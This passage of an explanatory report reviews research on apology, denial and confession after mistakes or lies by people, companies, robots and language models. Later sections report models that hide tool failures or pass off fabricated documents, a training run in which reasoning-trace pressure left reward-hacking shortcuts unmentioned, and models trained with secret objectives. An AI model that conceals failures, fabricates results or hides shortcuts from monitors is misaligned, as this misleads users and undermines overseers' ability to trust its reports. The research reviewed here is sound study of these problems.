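Apologising worked better when the speaker was accused of ignorance, and denial worked better when the accusation was fraud. Kim and colleagues explain this by noting that an apology both admits guilt and signals an intention not to do it again. A denial leaves the guilt in doubt but gives no sign that anything will change.

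An accountant who admits she didn't know the rules loses little trust, because she can learn them. If she admits fraud, she confirms that she was dishonest, which is more damaging and also gives people reason to doubt her promise to reform. The ratings fit this explanation. Once the researchers controlled for perceived integrity, the combination of allegation and reply no longer had a detectable effect on willingness to hire.

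A separate pilot study allows a rough estimate of how much trust each reply restored. Students in the pilot watched the film only until just after the allegation of fraud, when the accountant's integrity rating had fallen from 5.11 to 2.14. By that measure, denial restored about three-quarters of the lost trust and apology about a fifth. But the pilot used different students, and some of the recovery may have come from seeing the rest of the interview.

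### When the truth comes out

Kim and colleagues then showed the film to 444 other students, who afterwards read a ruling on the case by the state accountancy board. These are the ratings when the board found the accountant guilty:

| Offence | Earlier reply | Perceived integrity | Willingness to hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| She didn't know the tax rules | Apology | 4.60 | 4.21 |
| She didn't know the tax rules | Denial | 2.62 | 2.85 |
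| She did it on purpose | Apology | 2.63 | 4.07 |
| She did it on purpose | Denial | 2.72 | 2.82 |

Averaged over both offences, the accountant scored worse on all five of the study's measures after a denial that turned out to be false than after an apology. When the offence was ignorance, an accountant who denied her mistake received the same integrity rating as one who had confessed to fraud, because her lie had turned a competence violation into an integrity violation. A machine that makes an innocent error and then denies it runs the same risk.

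When the offence was deliberate, the false denial made students much less willing to hire the accountant but did not lower her integrity rating. Sebo and colleagues summarise this result as showing that people are trusted less after an exposed denial of an integrity violation than after an apology. That is true of hiring but not of the integrity ratings. Kim and colleagues call it irrational to judge a proven fraudster about equally unprincipled whether or not she also lied about the fraud, and they worry that this gives guilty people too little reason to be honest.

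Their figures allow a rough estimate of when a guilty person gains by denying fraud. Let p be the chance that proof emerges. Taking the ratings from the first study when it doesn't and from the second when it does, average willingness to hire is

denial: 4.45(1 − p) + 2.82p

apology: 3.57(1 − p) + 4.07p

The denial does better whenever p is below about 41%. When the fault was ignorance, an apology does better at any value of p. The 41% threshold is approximate because the two studies had different participants, but it is high enough to make denial tempting for anyone whose lies are hard to prove.

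The accountant study may also understate the damage done when a denial is exposed as false. Students read the ruling minutes after hearing the denial, before they had risked anything on it. Someone who had worked with the accountant for a year because they believed her would have more reason to be angry. But Kim and colleagues cite an experiment on cooperation in which admitting fault worked better after a short relationship and denial worked better after a longer one, so long-term users may not always prefer a confession.

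A denial can also be true. When the board cleared the accountant of fraud, students rated her integrity at 5.30 if she had denied it and only 3.39 if she had apologised. They seem to have been suspicious of an innocent person who confessed. Chatbots readily apologise for things they haven't done, so one that apologises whenever a user accuses it of lying may lose trust even if later evidence clears it.

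### Strong evidence that falls short of proof

Most accusations rest on evidence stronger than a rumour but weaker than an official ruling. *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt* (Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis, 2017) examined an accusation of this kind against a company rather than a person. In the study, 282 students at Lund University in Sweden read newspaper articles about Renergi, an invented energy company suspected of bribing foreign officials.

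In the weak-evidence version, investigators were still at work and the officials denied taking any money. In the strong-evidence version, a hidden camera had filmed an official accepting a bribe from a Renergi executive. Renergi then either admitted the bribery and apologised, or called the allegations groundless.

With weak evidence, students rated the company's integrity 3.59 out of 7 after a denial and 2.44 after an apology. The researchers expected the footage to reverse this, but denial still scored higher, at 3.16 to 2.43. The footage did remove denial's advantage in students' willingness to make themselves vulnerable to the company, which averaged 2.61 after a denial and 2.46 after an apology, a difference well within what chance could produce.

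Three things may explain why some people believed a company caught on film. Fuoli and colleagues point out that students found the evidence strong but not conclusive, rating it 4.84 out of 7 on average. The denial was also flat and confident, with no supporting argument for readers to dispute. And Swedes, who tend to trust their courts, may have thought a guilty company wouldn't dare to lie. These explanations are guesses made after the fact. All the integrity ratings were below the middle of the scale, so denial limited the damage but didn't make Renergi look honest.

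The middle ground matters for AI because a transcript can prove that a chatbot made a false statement without proving that it lied. Jones and colleagues' students were in this position. Nobody can plausibly deny the false statement, but a machine or its maker can still deny that it was deliberate.

A sympathetic tone may make denial more effective still. In *Denial and Empathy* (Bagdasarov, Connelly and Johnson, 2019), 240 students read a story in which they lost a promotion, or everyone lost their bonus, because their boss was dishonest. When they confronted him, he apologised or denied it, and in half the stories he also showed that he understood their anger. Empathy helped in general, and students saw markedly more integrity in him when he combined it with a denial. Language models could easily produce this combination, but no experiment described here has tested it with a machine.

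### A robot that denies what its opponent saw

Echo's opponents had much better evidence than a rumour, because they had seen the robot break its promise. Sebo and colleagues compared four groups of 20 or 21 players:

| As it froze the ship | After the round | Froze Echo at first chance | Trust in Echo (1–7) | Agreed that Echo lied (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Oh no! I hit the wrong button!" | Apologised for pushing the wrong button | 14% | 3.54 | 5.05 |
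| "Oh no! I hit the wrong button!" | Denied pushing the button | 29% | 2.73 | ≈5.7 |
| "Yes! You're immobilized!" | Apologised for breaking its promise | 30% | 2.88 | 6.50 |
| "Yes! You're immobilized!" | Denied breaking its promise | 60% | ≈3.2 | 5.05 |

The two figures marked ≈ follow from the paper's other averages.

Both the gloating and the denial made retaliation more likely. Across the two framings, 44% of players froze Echo after a denial and 22% after an apology, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between 60% and 30% is less certain (p = 0.057), since it amounts to 12 players compared with 6. Many of those who hit back mentioned retaliation when asked what had influenced their choices, including one who had wanted "to get Echo back for lying".

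In both apologies, Echo added that it wouldn't happen again, whereas neither denial contained any commitment about the rest of the game. This gave the apologies an advantage unrelated to remorse, because players who heard one had a renewed truce to protect. In Kim and colleagues' film, the accountant offered reassurance about the future whether she apologised or issued a denial. A version of the game in which Echo denied the act but repeated its promise would show how much of the difference between apology and denial came from the promise.

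The questionnaire at the end of the game gave different results. After the wrong-button excuse, players trusted Echo more if it apologised, as Kim and colleagues would predict. After the gloating, they trusted it slightly more if it denied everything, also as predicted, but the difference was not significant. So the group that retaliated most did not report the least trust. Sebo and colleagues suggest that players retaliated on a gut reaction and gave a more considered judgement in the questionnaire.

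On a separate measure, the robot Echo seemed warmer after an apology than after a denial, with average ratings of 5.50 and 4.67 out of 9.

The strangest result is in the last column of the table. Players agreed less strongly that Echo had lied when it denied freezing them than when it apologised, even though the denial was plainly false after the gloating and should have counted as a second lie on top of the broken promise. One likely reason is that in the apology, Echo admitted that it had promised not to freeze the player and then did. The denial ended with Echo saying it didn't know how the freeze had happened, which hinted at a malfunction. People know that robots malfunction, so that excuse is more believable from a robot than from a person.

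Admitting the lie may have hurt trust on the hospital drive in Rogers and colleagues' study because drivers learned something new from it. Echo's opponents already knew about the broken promise. The admission still strengthened their belief that Echo had lied, but they retaliated less than players who heard a denial. People may want a machine to admit deception even when the admission makes them think worse of it.

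The retaliation didn't last. Players who had heard Echo gloat used 45% of their first power-ups to freeze it, but only about 19% of their next two. The other players froze it about 21% of the time throughout. Echo broke no more promises in the meantime, and in round 8 it openly passed up a chance to freeze the player again. Its good behaviour may have calmed people, or they may have felt that one act of revenge was enough. Twelve players froze Echo only once, at the first chance.

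Twenty players felt that they had promised Echo not to freeze it, and 18 of them never froze it, even though Echo had already broken its side of the bargain. Only about half of the other players refrained. The 20 also trusted Echo more at the end, perhaps because people who readily make promises to a robot are trusting to begin with.

### Denial by a teammate

Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf found extra discomfort after denials even in cooperative games with the robot Pepper, although people may be more forgiving of a partner than of an opponent like Echo. The discomfort arose whether Pepper had played badly or cheated. If denial suited integrity violations by robots as it does those by people, it should have caused less discomfort after cheating.

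Discomfort and distrust followed different patterns, though, in Nagy's online game with the same model of robot. After Pepper had kept its coins, participants' average discomfort was highest when it denied responsibility (3.37) and lowest when it apologised (2.55). Yet average trust and willingness to work with it again were higher after denials than after repeated apologies, although none of these differences was statistically detectable.

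Results for ordinary mistakes conflict too. *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025) reports that a robot in a game could repair trust by denying its mistake, justifying it or promising to do better. In Esterwood and Robert's virtual factory, however, participants rated the robot's integrity lower when it denied its mistake about a serial number than when it acknowledged the error. They had checked the number themselves, so they knew the denial was false. A World Economic Forum article (2023) quotes the same researchers as saying that trust did not fully recover after three violations, whichever reply the robot gave.

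The advice to apologise for incompetence and deny dishonesty is also hard to apply to robots, because people may not classify robots' failures that way. In an online experiment with 743 observations, Zhang (2021) compared denial, two kinds of apology and no repair after several types of technical failure. The results suggest that people distinguish competence from integrity somewhat differently in machines than in humans. Designers can't match a robot's reply to the type of violation if users see dishonesty in what the designers consider a bug.

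### The case against machines that deny what they did

Sebo and colleagues doubt that designers should use denial, even where it works. They object to a robot denying something it did or presenting a deliberate act as an accident. Either can mislead people about what the robot can do and what it is likely to do next. Either can also break the moral rules people expect robots to follow, which could destroy trust altogether.

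In their own experiment, the most successful of Echo's four responses was to say that it had hit the wrong button and then apologise. This excuse was false, because the researchers had programmed Echo to freeze the ship in round 3. They explained the deception to participants afterwards. A company that chose its robot's replies only by testing which ones preserved trust could easily settle on the same false excuse.

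Fuoli and colleagues raise a similar objection about companies. They insist that their results are not advice and that companies should never lie to the public. Their experiment measured only immediate reactions, but most people are paying attention in the first days of a scandal, so a false denial that holds up for a week may give a guilty company most of what it wants.

False denials also cause practical harm. If Echo's owner believed the robot had hit the wrong button, she would ask for a bigger button. She would have no reason to ask why its software ranks winning above keeping a promise, and the same fault could then cause trouble where more is at stake than a game.

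They also make true denials less useful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all accusations against a delivery robot are correct. If innocent robots always deny and guilty ones deny only 20% of the time, the chance that a robot is guilty after denying the accusation is

0.20 / (0.20 + 1) ≈ 17%

If the makers train guilty robots to deny every time, that chance rises to 50%, the same as before the robot answered. Customers would then learn nothing from a denial, and a robot that had left the parcel at the door could not clear itself by saying so.

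## How much trust comes back, and does it survive a second offence?

Apologies and other repairs bring back little of the trust a robot loses when it makes a mistake. In one experiment, nothing the robot said after three mistakes fully restored trust. Some people forgive more readily than others. Nearly all these findings come from honest errors in short, low-stakes tasks, so they are weak evidence of what happens after a lie.

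### What 22 experiments add up to

Experiments on robot apologies have had mixed results. In *Having the Right Attitude* (2022), Esterwood and Robert list seven. Apologies repaired trust in three, had no effect in three, and made things worse in one.

*Repairing Trust in Robots?* (2025), a later meta-analysis by the same two researchers, covers 22 studies with 3,763 participants and compares each repair with no repair. The overall benefit was statistically significant but small, and apologies and explanations did best. Esterwood called the effect so small "that it's not practically meaningful" in an article from the University of Michigan School of Information (Hindi, 2025, *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*).

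Researchers often express an effect as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By a common convention, a d of about 0.2 is small. If repairs have an effect of that size and scores follow a bell curve, the chance that a random person who heard a repair trusts the robot more than a random person who heard nothing is

Φ(0.2 / √2) ≈ 56%

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A useless repair would give 50%.

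A mistake damages trust much more than a repair restores it. Esterwood and Robert's 2022 experiment compared a robot that made a mistake and stayed silent with one that made no mistakes. The first mistake had an effect of d = 1.76, or about 89% on the same measure. A repair worth d = 0.2 would undo about a ninth of the damage. This estimate is rough because it combines different studies and the experiment was small. The plausible range for the damage is 0.78 to 2.71, so the repair could undo anywhere from 7% to 26% of it.

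A small effect would also explain why the individual experiments disagree. A researcher needs about 390 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.2. With 20 in each, the chance is about 10%. Most small experiments would therefore miss a real benefit, and a few would show a large benefit or harm by chance.

The repairs may help even less than this small benefit suggests, because they are compared with a silent robot, which may lose trust by seeming evasive. But an apology takes almost no effort, and a company with millions of customers might think a tiny average benefit well worth having.

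### Three mistakes in a row

Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *Three Strikes and you are out!*, tested whether attempts to repair trust still work when a robot keeps failing. According to UMSI's news release *Robot* (2023), 240 people worked in a virtual warehouse, checking the serial numbers of boxes that a robot fetched. The robot made three mistakes and responded with apologies, denials, explanations or promises, depending on the group.

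By the end, no strategy had fully restored the robot's overall trustworthiness, or its ratings for ability and integrity. Apologies, explanations and promises restored its benevolence rating about equally well. Denials were the least effective strategy throughout.

Participants were right not to restore their ability ratings fully after the repair. The robot got three boxes in ten wrong, so a repair that fully restored those ratings would have produced overtrust.

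In the news release, Robert says the results support the adage "three strikes and you're out". *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), a robotics paper, similarly summarises the research as showing that verbal repairs become less effective as violations accumulate. But this experiment measured trustworthiness only once, as Esterwood (2023) acknowledges in *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction*, so it can't show that the third mistake was decisive. The repairs may have been just as weak after the first mistake.

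Webb and colleagues add that the robot's next mistake may have come before trust had time to recover. In two related experiments, the mistakes came at boxes 3, 6 and 9 of ten. If *Three Strikes* used the same schedule, participants saw the robot get only one box right between its last mistake and their final ratings.

The 2022 experiment tracks trust more closely, because its 100 participants rated the robot just before and just after each mistake. They were split into five groups of 20, one for each strategy and one in which the robot stayed silent. Compared with a flawless robot, the silent one lost about 1.1 more points of trust at the first mistake, 0.9 at the second and 1.0 at the third. The loss was similar each time, with no sign of a sudden collapse.

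The robot's reply made no detectable difference to the loss of trust after any of the three mistakes, though with groups of 20, the study could easily have missed a small one. After the second mistake, the effect of a repair depended significantly on people's attitudes to robots, but the reply by itself had no significant effect (p = 0.30). Esterwood's later overview nevertheless says that repairs significantly affected trust at that point.

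The robot also repeated the same sentence after each mistake, so the repetition may be part of the problem. Esterwood notes that researchers have rarely tested combinations of repairs and knows of no study that varies their order.

The second offence may also do less damage if it looks like the first. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again*, had 54 people work with a robot that failed repeatedly at a physical task. Trust fell less when the robot kept failing in the same way than when its failures varied. This may be because people see a repeated failure as one fault they can work around, but can't predict what will go wrong next when the failures vary.

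A second failure can still make people stop using a robot. In Naderi and colleagues' construction study, where the robot apologised each time, 90% of the 30 participants were willing to give it another similar task after one failure, and 63% were after two.

### Who forgives a robot?

An apology seems to work better on people who think the robot can feel. *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023) used the same kind of warehouse task with 400 people, split into five equal groups. The robot apologised for its mistakes in one group, denied them in another, promised to do better in a third, said nothing in a fourth and made no mistakes in the fifth. Beforehand, participants rated how far they thought the robot could have feelings and how far it could act on intentions.

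When the robot apologised, people who had rated it higher on having feelings lost less trust, by 0.44 points for each extra point in their rating. The figure was 0.32 for denials, 0.15 for silence and about zero for promises. Whether people thought the robot had intentions made no detectable difference.

Esterwood and Robert conclude that apologies and denials both work better on people who see a robot as having feelings, perhaps because the robot then seems more sincere. But these people may be more lenient whatever the robot does, so both responses need to be compared with silence. That comparison gives firmer evidence for apologies. The link with perceived feelings was stronger for apologies than for silence (p = 0.025), while the difference between denials and silence could be due to chance (p = 0.147).

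The pattern didn't detectably change between the first mistake and the third, so an apology may keep working on this group even when the robot keeps making mistakes. That gives companies a reason to build robots that appear to have feelings, which Esterwood and Robert warn could itself be deceptive.

Making a robot look more human may not help repair trust. Esterwood's overview describes an earlier experiment in which apologies, denials and promises led to lower integrity ratings when they came from a human-like robot than from a machine-like one.

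Attitudes towards robots may matter too. In the 2022 experiment, participants first said how much they would like working with a robot or receiving work from one. After the second mistake, promises limited the damage best among people who liked the idea, and may have been the worst reply for people who didn't. Denials showed the opposite tendency.

Esterwood and Robert attribute this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. Someone who likes robots and has just watched one fail can keep their good opinion by believing its promise. But the researchers didn't measure discomfort, and the result is fragile. Attitude made a detectable difference at only one of the three mistakes, with a p-value of 0.03. A strict correction for testing all three would require a p-value below about 0.017.

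Generally trusting people aren't necessarily more forgiving. In the experiment with 400 people, more trusting participants lost more trust after a mistake, possibly because they had more trust to lose. Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf found that trusting people were more receptive to apologies, but a trusting disposition made no difference on most of their measures.

Naderi and colleagues looked separately at the five participants with the most favourable attitudes to robots and the five with the least favourable. The enthusiasts lost little trust after a failure, and the apology didn't raise their trust. In one of the two tasks, the sceptics trusted the robot even less after it apologised. Several sceptics said that on a noisy building site, with time running short, they would rather the robot fixed the problem than apologised. Groups of five are too small to prove much, but the complaint is sensible.

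### What an apology leaves unrepaired

An apology can make a robot seem nicer without making it seem much more reliable. In a study by Naderi and colleagues, a robot delivered foam bricks in one task and counted bricks in the other, succeeding and then failing in each. On a 100-point scale, average trust in the delivery task fell from 76.5 after the success to 57.0 after the failure, then rose to 65.6 after the robot showed a sad face and apologised aloud. The recovery was 44% of the loss in the delivery task and 38% in the counting task. Every participant saw the apology, so some of this recovery might have happened without it.

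In the delivery task, ratings of the robot's warmth and communication rose to the high 70s after the apology, above where they had started. Ratings of its competence and consistency had fallen to the low 50s and recovered only to the low 60s.

The questionnaire may explain part of this difference. Participants rated whether the robot was friendly, communicated effectively and gave appropriate feedback, and apologising involves something close to all three. None of the 14 statements was about honesty. After a lie, scores on a scale like this could recover well even if people still didn't believe what the robot said.

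Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, studied what people do. In each of 60 rounds, participants either let a robot deliver medicine in a simulated hospital or steered it themselves. The robot succeeded 75% of the time and gave one of four replies when it failed. From the choices of 16 people, the researchers estimated how likely each event was to move someone between a state of low trust and a state of high trust:

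| Event | Low trust became high | High trust stayed high |
|---|---|---|
| Successful delivery | 21% | 100% |
| Failure with a long explanation | 10% | 74% |
| Failure with an apology and a promise | 4% | 67% |
| Failure with a short explanation | 0% | 83% |
| Failure with a denial | 0% | 88% |

A success was about twice as likely as the best message to win back a distrustful person. In the UMSI release, Esterwood similarly advises that a robot should master a new task before it tries to repair trust, but adds that people may not give it the chance. In the hospital results, for example, when people with low trust steered the robot themselves, their trust always stayed low.

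Denial was the best way for the hospital robot to keep trust high, although it did worst in *Three Strikes*. The difference may be due to the evidence participants had. The hospital robot blamed things participants couldn't check, such as wrong room information, while people in the warehouse had read the serial number themselves.

In the hospital, keeping trust high didn't serve the participants. They earned 50 points when the robot succeeded, lost 100 when it failed, and earned 30 by steering it themselves. Letting the robot deliver was therefore worth, on average,

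0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points

so they would have scored more by never relying on it. The reply that best preserved trust also encouraged a losing choice. The study was tiny and had no group in which the robot stayed silent. Each round also featured a differently named robot, so people were judging the fleet rather than forgiving one offender.

### From mistakes to lies

Probably no more than three of the 22 pooled studies (14%) involved deception, because Harland and colleagues' review names only three experiments on unethical behaviour by machines. Sebo and colleagues' game with Echo doesn't qualify, because it had no silent group. Deception also seems rare in the 2022 paper by Esterwood and Robert, which discusses ten experiments on the four main strategies. The violations it describes are mostly wrong items, bad advice and poor navigation.

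With so few deception studies, a pooled average could hide the fact that apologies backfire after lies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that repairs had an effect of +0.26 in 19 studies of errors and −0.20 in three studies of lies. With equal weights, the average would be

(19 × 0.26 − 3 × 0.20) / 22 ≈ 0.20

which looks like a small benefit. Harm after a lie is a realistic possibility, since admitting the deception seems to have lowered trust on Rogers and colleagues' hospital drive.

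Repetition should also matter more for lies. The earlier worked example compared a machine that might be unreliable with one that might be deceptive, both starting at a 5% chance. Suppose each machine now follows the warehouse timetable, with two good acts before every violation, and that the user has proof of each lie:

| Violation | Chance of unreliability after an error | Chance of deception after a lie |
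|---|---|---|
| First | 13% | 44% |
| Second | 30% | 92% |
| Third | 55% | 99% |

After the second lie, hardly anything the machine says could reduce the user's suspicion much. An apology that halved the odds would lower it only from 92% to 86%, compared with a drop from 30% to 17% after the second error.

Real people may be slower to give up on a liar. In Schweitzer and colleagues' money game, people whose partner had just broken a promise were still swayed by a second one, but they thought the partner was human. No experiment described here has followed people's trust in a machine that is caught lying, attempts a repair and then lies again. The closest is Nagy's game, which tested repeated selfishness rather than lying.

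The stakes in these experiments were also far lower than in many real cases of deception. In the 400-person warehouse experiment, participants earned a point for catching a wrong box, the same as for approving a right one, so a mistake they noticed only took up their time. They earned $15 an hour, and the best scorers received a $5 bonus. Someone who discovers that an assistant has lied about her medical results has much more reason to be angry, so the experiments probably understate the damage a serious lie would do.

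The sessions were also short, lasting 15 to 25 minutes in the warehouse and up to two hours on the mock building site, and no participants returned a week later. By then their anger might have faded, or they might have thought over what happened and trusted the robot less, so it isn't clear whether a longer study would find more trust or less.

Another concern is that people in the online samples were probably paying closer attention to the robot's mistakes and excuses than an ordinary worker would on a busy day. To get 400 usable participants, Esterwood and Robert had to exclude and replace 296 others who failed attention checks, about 43% of everyone who took part.

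Their answers are also weak evidence about reliance. Participants had to check every box whether or not they trusted the robot, so the researchers could measure trust only by asking three questions about it. The study therefore couldn't show whether people go back to accepting a machine's reports unchecked after a lie, which is often the important question.

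## Does an AI's apology or confession predict what it will do next?

An apology predicts better behaviour from some AI models and worse behaviour from others, so it is of little use to someone who doesn't know the model's record. Confessions are more reliable if developers have trained the model to give them, but a model that confesses may still do the same thing again.

### When an apology carries no information

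In their review, Harland and colleagues write that people can use an apology to adjust how much they trust the offender and what they expect from them. They treat promising to reform and actually reforming as separate components of an apology. In their example, a café server who is distracted by a phone and spills coffee on a customer's book promises to keep the phone away, then puts it away.

An AI's promise not to deceive again is what game theorists call cheap talk, a message that requires no sacrifice and doesn't bind the sender. Cheap talk can be informative when both sides want the same outcome, as when two people arrange where to meet. But an AI that will deceive its user again gains at least as much from an accepted apology as one that won't.

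By Bayes' rule, an apology changes the odds that the AI will reoffend to

odds before the apology × (share of reoffenders that apologise / share of non-reoffenders that apologise)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all assistants caught lying will lie again. If 90% of these reoffenders and 90% of the others apologise, an apology leaves the chance of another lie at 50%. If only 30% of the reoffenders apologise but 90% of the others still do, an apology lowers the chance to 25%. If 90% of the reoffenders apologise but only 60% of the others do, an apology raises it to 60%.

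Researchers can measure how often an AI apologises and what it does afterwards.

### Four models and a Prisoner's Dilemma

Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, used the Prisoner's Dilemma to test whether four commercial language models cooperate after apologising. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the standard version, each player got 2 penalty points if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got none and the other got 10. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Two other versions changed some of the penalties but kept this conflict.

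The researchers made up the first round and told each agent what it and its opponent had done. Each agent then decided whether to apologise, in at most 30 words, and chose a reason from a list that included remorse and repairing trust. Both agents saw each other's decisions and messages before making their next move. In most of the 8,160 games, they also received information about one earlier round. Every agent played against a copy of the same model.

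These are the shares of games in which the agent cooperated on its next move:

| Model | Who had defected | After an apology | Without an apology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Only the agent | 73% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Both | 79% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Only the opponent | 48% | 68% |
| Mistral Large 3 | Both | 49% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | Only the agent | 96% | Too few games |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Only the agent | 99% | Too few games |

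When Claude alone had defected, the odds that it would cooperate next were about four times as high if it apologised. When both Mistral agents had defected, the odds of cooperation were about a sixteenth as high with an apology as without one. Experience with Claude's apologies would therefore mislead people about what Mistral's predict.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini almost always apologised after defecting and then cooperated. Their apologies were accurate but added almost no information, because an opponent who knew the model's record could have predicted its cooperation before it apologised.

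Mistral also apologised when it was the victim. In the 30 games where only its opponent had defected and neither agent knew about an earlier round, both agents apologised and then defected every time. The agents' stated reasons didn't help much in predicting their next move either. In games with an earlier round, when the only agent to have defected said it wanted to repair trust, both agents cooperated next about 74% of the time in Claude's games and 23% in Mistral's.

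These associations don't show that apologising changed what any model did. The agents chose whether to apologise, and something else may have influenced both that choice and whether they then cooperated. For example, after Claude alone had defected, it apologised in about 70% of games if both agents had apologised in the previous round, but in 23% if only Claude had. A friendlier history might have made Claude more likely both to apologise and to cooperate.

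An apology can still help predict cooperation without causing it. But someone who already knows the history may learn less from Claude's apology than they would expect from the gap between 73% and 41%. A developer who trained Claude to apologise more often would also have no reason to expect more cooperation.

Some broken promises may have been misunderstandings. "Option A" meant defection and "Option B" meant cooperation. In one game, Claude proposed that both players choose B and then chose A, which looks like a broken promise. In another, it described A as cooperating and then chose it, so it did what it said but seems to have misread the game.

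The experiment also doesn't show how these models would treat people, since each agent faced only a copy of itself. Defecting is different from lying. The researchers recorded only one move after each apology, so an agent that cooperated then might have defected in the next round.

### Apologies that cost something

In a second experiment, an apologising agent could offer compensation by taking on some of its opponent's penalty points. Ufeoshi and colleagues cite a study by Ohtsubo and Watanabe in which people thought apologies were more sincere when the apologiser gave up more to make them. If offering compensation also predicted cooperation, people would be right to take it into account.

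Each model played 30 games in which it alone had defected. The last two columns cover only the games in which it paid:

| Model | Games in which it paid | Average payment | It cooperated next | Its opponent cooperated next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 4.4 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 5.0 points | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 | 3.7 points | 36% | 43% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 | 3.5 points | 60% | 3% |

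Mistral paid every time, but it defected in 40% of the games that followed. It also paid in all 30 games in which both players had defected, and then defected again in 70% of them. Both players cooperated in 3 of the 14 games where Claude paid and 9 of the 16 where it only apologised, but with so few games the difference could be due to chance.

Gemini cooperated in all 30 games, whether or not it paid, so the payment didn't help predict its behaviour. Its opponents cooperated in all 8 games where Gemini paid but in only 4 of the 22 where it didn't, so the payment may have persuaded them to trust it.

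An agent gives up the same amount in a one-off transfer whether or not it will reoffend, as does a company making a single compensation payment. The loss in this experiment was also hardly real, because the researchers showed the agents their adjusted penalties but never counted those penalties towards a later score.

### Agents that hide their failures

An AI can apologize only after somebody knows that something went wrong. People who give a task to an AI agent often see only its final report, which may leave out the failure.

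Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models 200 tasks that they could not properly complete. In some, the tool for reading a file was broken. On average, the models gave an answer without mentioning this in 62.5% of cases. The rate ranged from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi-k2.

In other tasks, the agent was asked to download a document that didn't exist and then do a second job. In 45% of these cases, on average, the agent wrote a fake document and passed it off as the real one. The researchers did not count fakes that contained any hint of being artificial, so GPT-5, which often wrote fake documents but always labelled them, scored zero.

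Telling agents not to guess and to report any problems reduced the rate of concealment from 64–83% to 25–50% in the three models the researchers tested this way. A one-letter answer leaves an agent no room to mention a broken tool, and dropping the requirement for a fixed answer format, such as multiple choice, also reduced concealment.

Guo and colleagues count a case as deception whenever the final report overstates how successful the agent's actions were, even through careless omission. They suggest that training rewards complete-looking answers and that agents treat error messages as minor glitches. In some records, though, the agent had the relevant information. In one, a search for a drug dose returned "Dose found: None", and the agent then stated a specific dose.

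Those models all date from 2025 or earlier. *DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, most of them newer, on 1,532 pairs of tasks. Each pair had an ordinary version and one that added pressure, a reward, a gap in checking or a conflict between goals. GPT-5.6 Sol deceived in about 2% of the ordinary tasks and in 32% to 48% of the altered ones, depending on the type of task. In long tasks, Grok 4.5's deception rate rose from 3% in the ordinary versions to almost 100% in the altered ones.

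These results make an honest record after an apology less reassuring. A user might check a hundred reports on ordinary work, find them all honest, and still have little idea whether the agent will report honestly when it is about to miss a deadline.

On average, models deceived less often in altered tasks that involved coding (37%), where tests can check the work, than in those that involved other uses of tools (51%) or long projects (87%). But Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 deceived more often in the altered coding tasks (about two-thirds) than in the altered tool tasks (just over a third), so the possibility of a check evidently doesn't prevent deception in every model.

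### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a supervisor who reads it may find what the model left out of its final report. This works only if the model keeps writing down what it is doing.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning. Google examined a small training run, not part of any production model, for signs that the model was taking shortcuts to get a high score without doing the task as intended.

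During the run, language about shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those features track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. On that assumption, unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell from about 89 to 80. A supervisor who counted only the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would have seen a small improvement even though the behaviour had become worse.

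In a comparable run without direct pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at a roughly constant rate, so the pressure probably caused the silence. User ratings that favour vague apologies could similarly push a chatbot towards silence.

### Training models to confess

Developers can also reward a model for admitting what it did. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment in which a version of GPT-5 Thinking gave an answer, then wrote a separate confession about whether it had followed its instructions. Another model scored the confession only for honesty, and this score did not affect the reward for the answer, so admitting to cheating did not reduce the model's reward in training.

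In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labeled its sentences "(12)" or "(18)", but some of the counts were wrong. In its confession, the model admitted that it had not met the requirement.

In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, so it understates the share of violations that went unconfessed. That share would be about 9% if the model broke its instructions in half of the cases, and 44% if it broke them in a tenth.

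OpenAI attributes most of these misses to confusion, such as when the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed its mistake. The company also trained a model with a grader that was easy to fool. The model learned to fool the grader with its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all of its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that it is usually easier to give a true account with evidence than to invent a consistent false one.

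The promise not to penalise a model for confessing applies only during training. OpenAI wants to use confessions to find and diagnose misbehaviour, which developers would presumably try to correct. A model could therefore still have a reason to hide a goal that its developers would remove, and this small experiment can't rule that out.

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, tested confessions about hidden goals. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. In these, the model answered a school-level question, wrongly half the time, and then said truthfully whether its answer had been correct. They then gave it longer tasks with a secret objective that it was told not to reveal. In one, it had to book flights for a group of visitors while secretly using only American Airlines, even though those flights cost far more.

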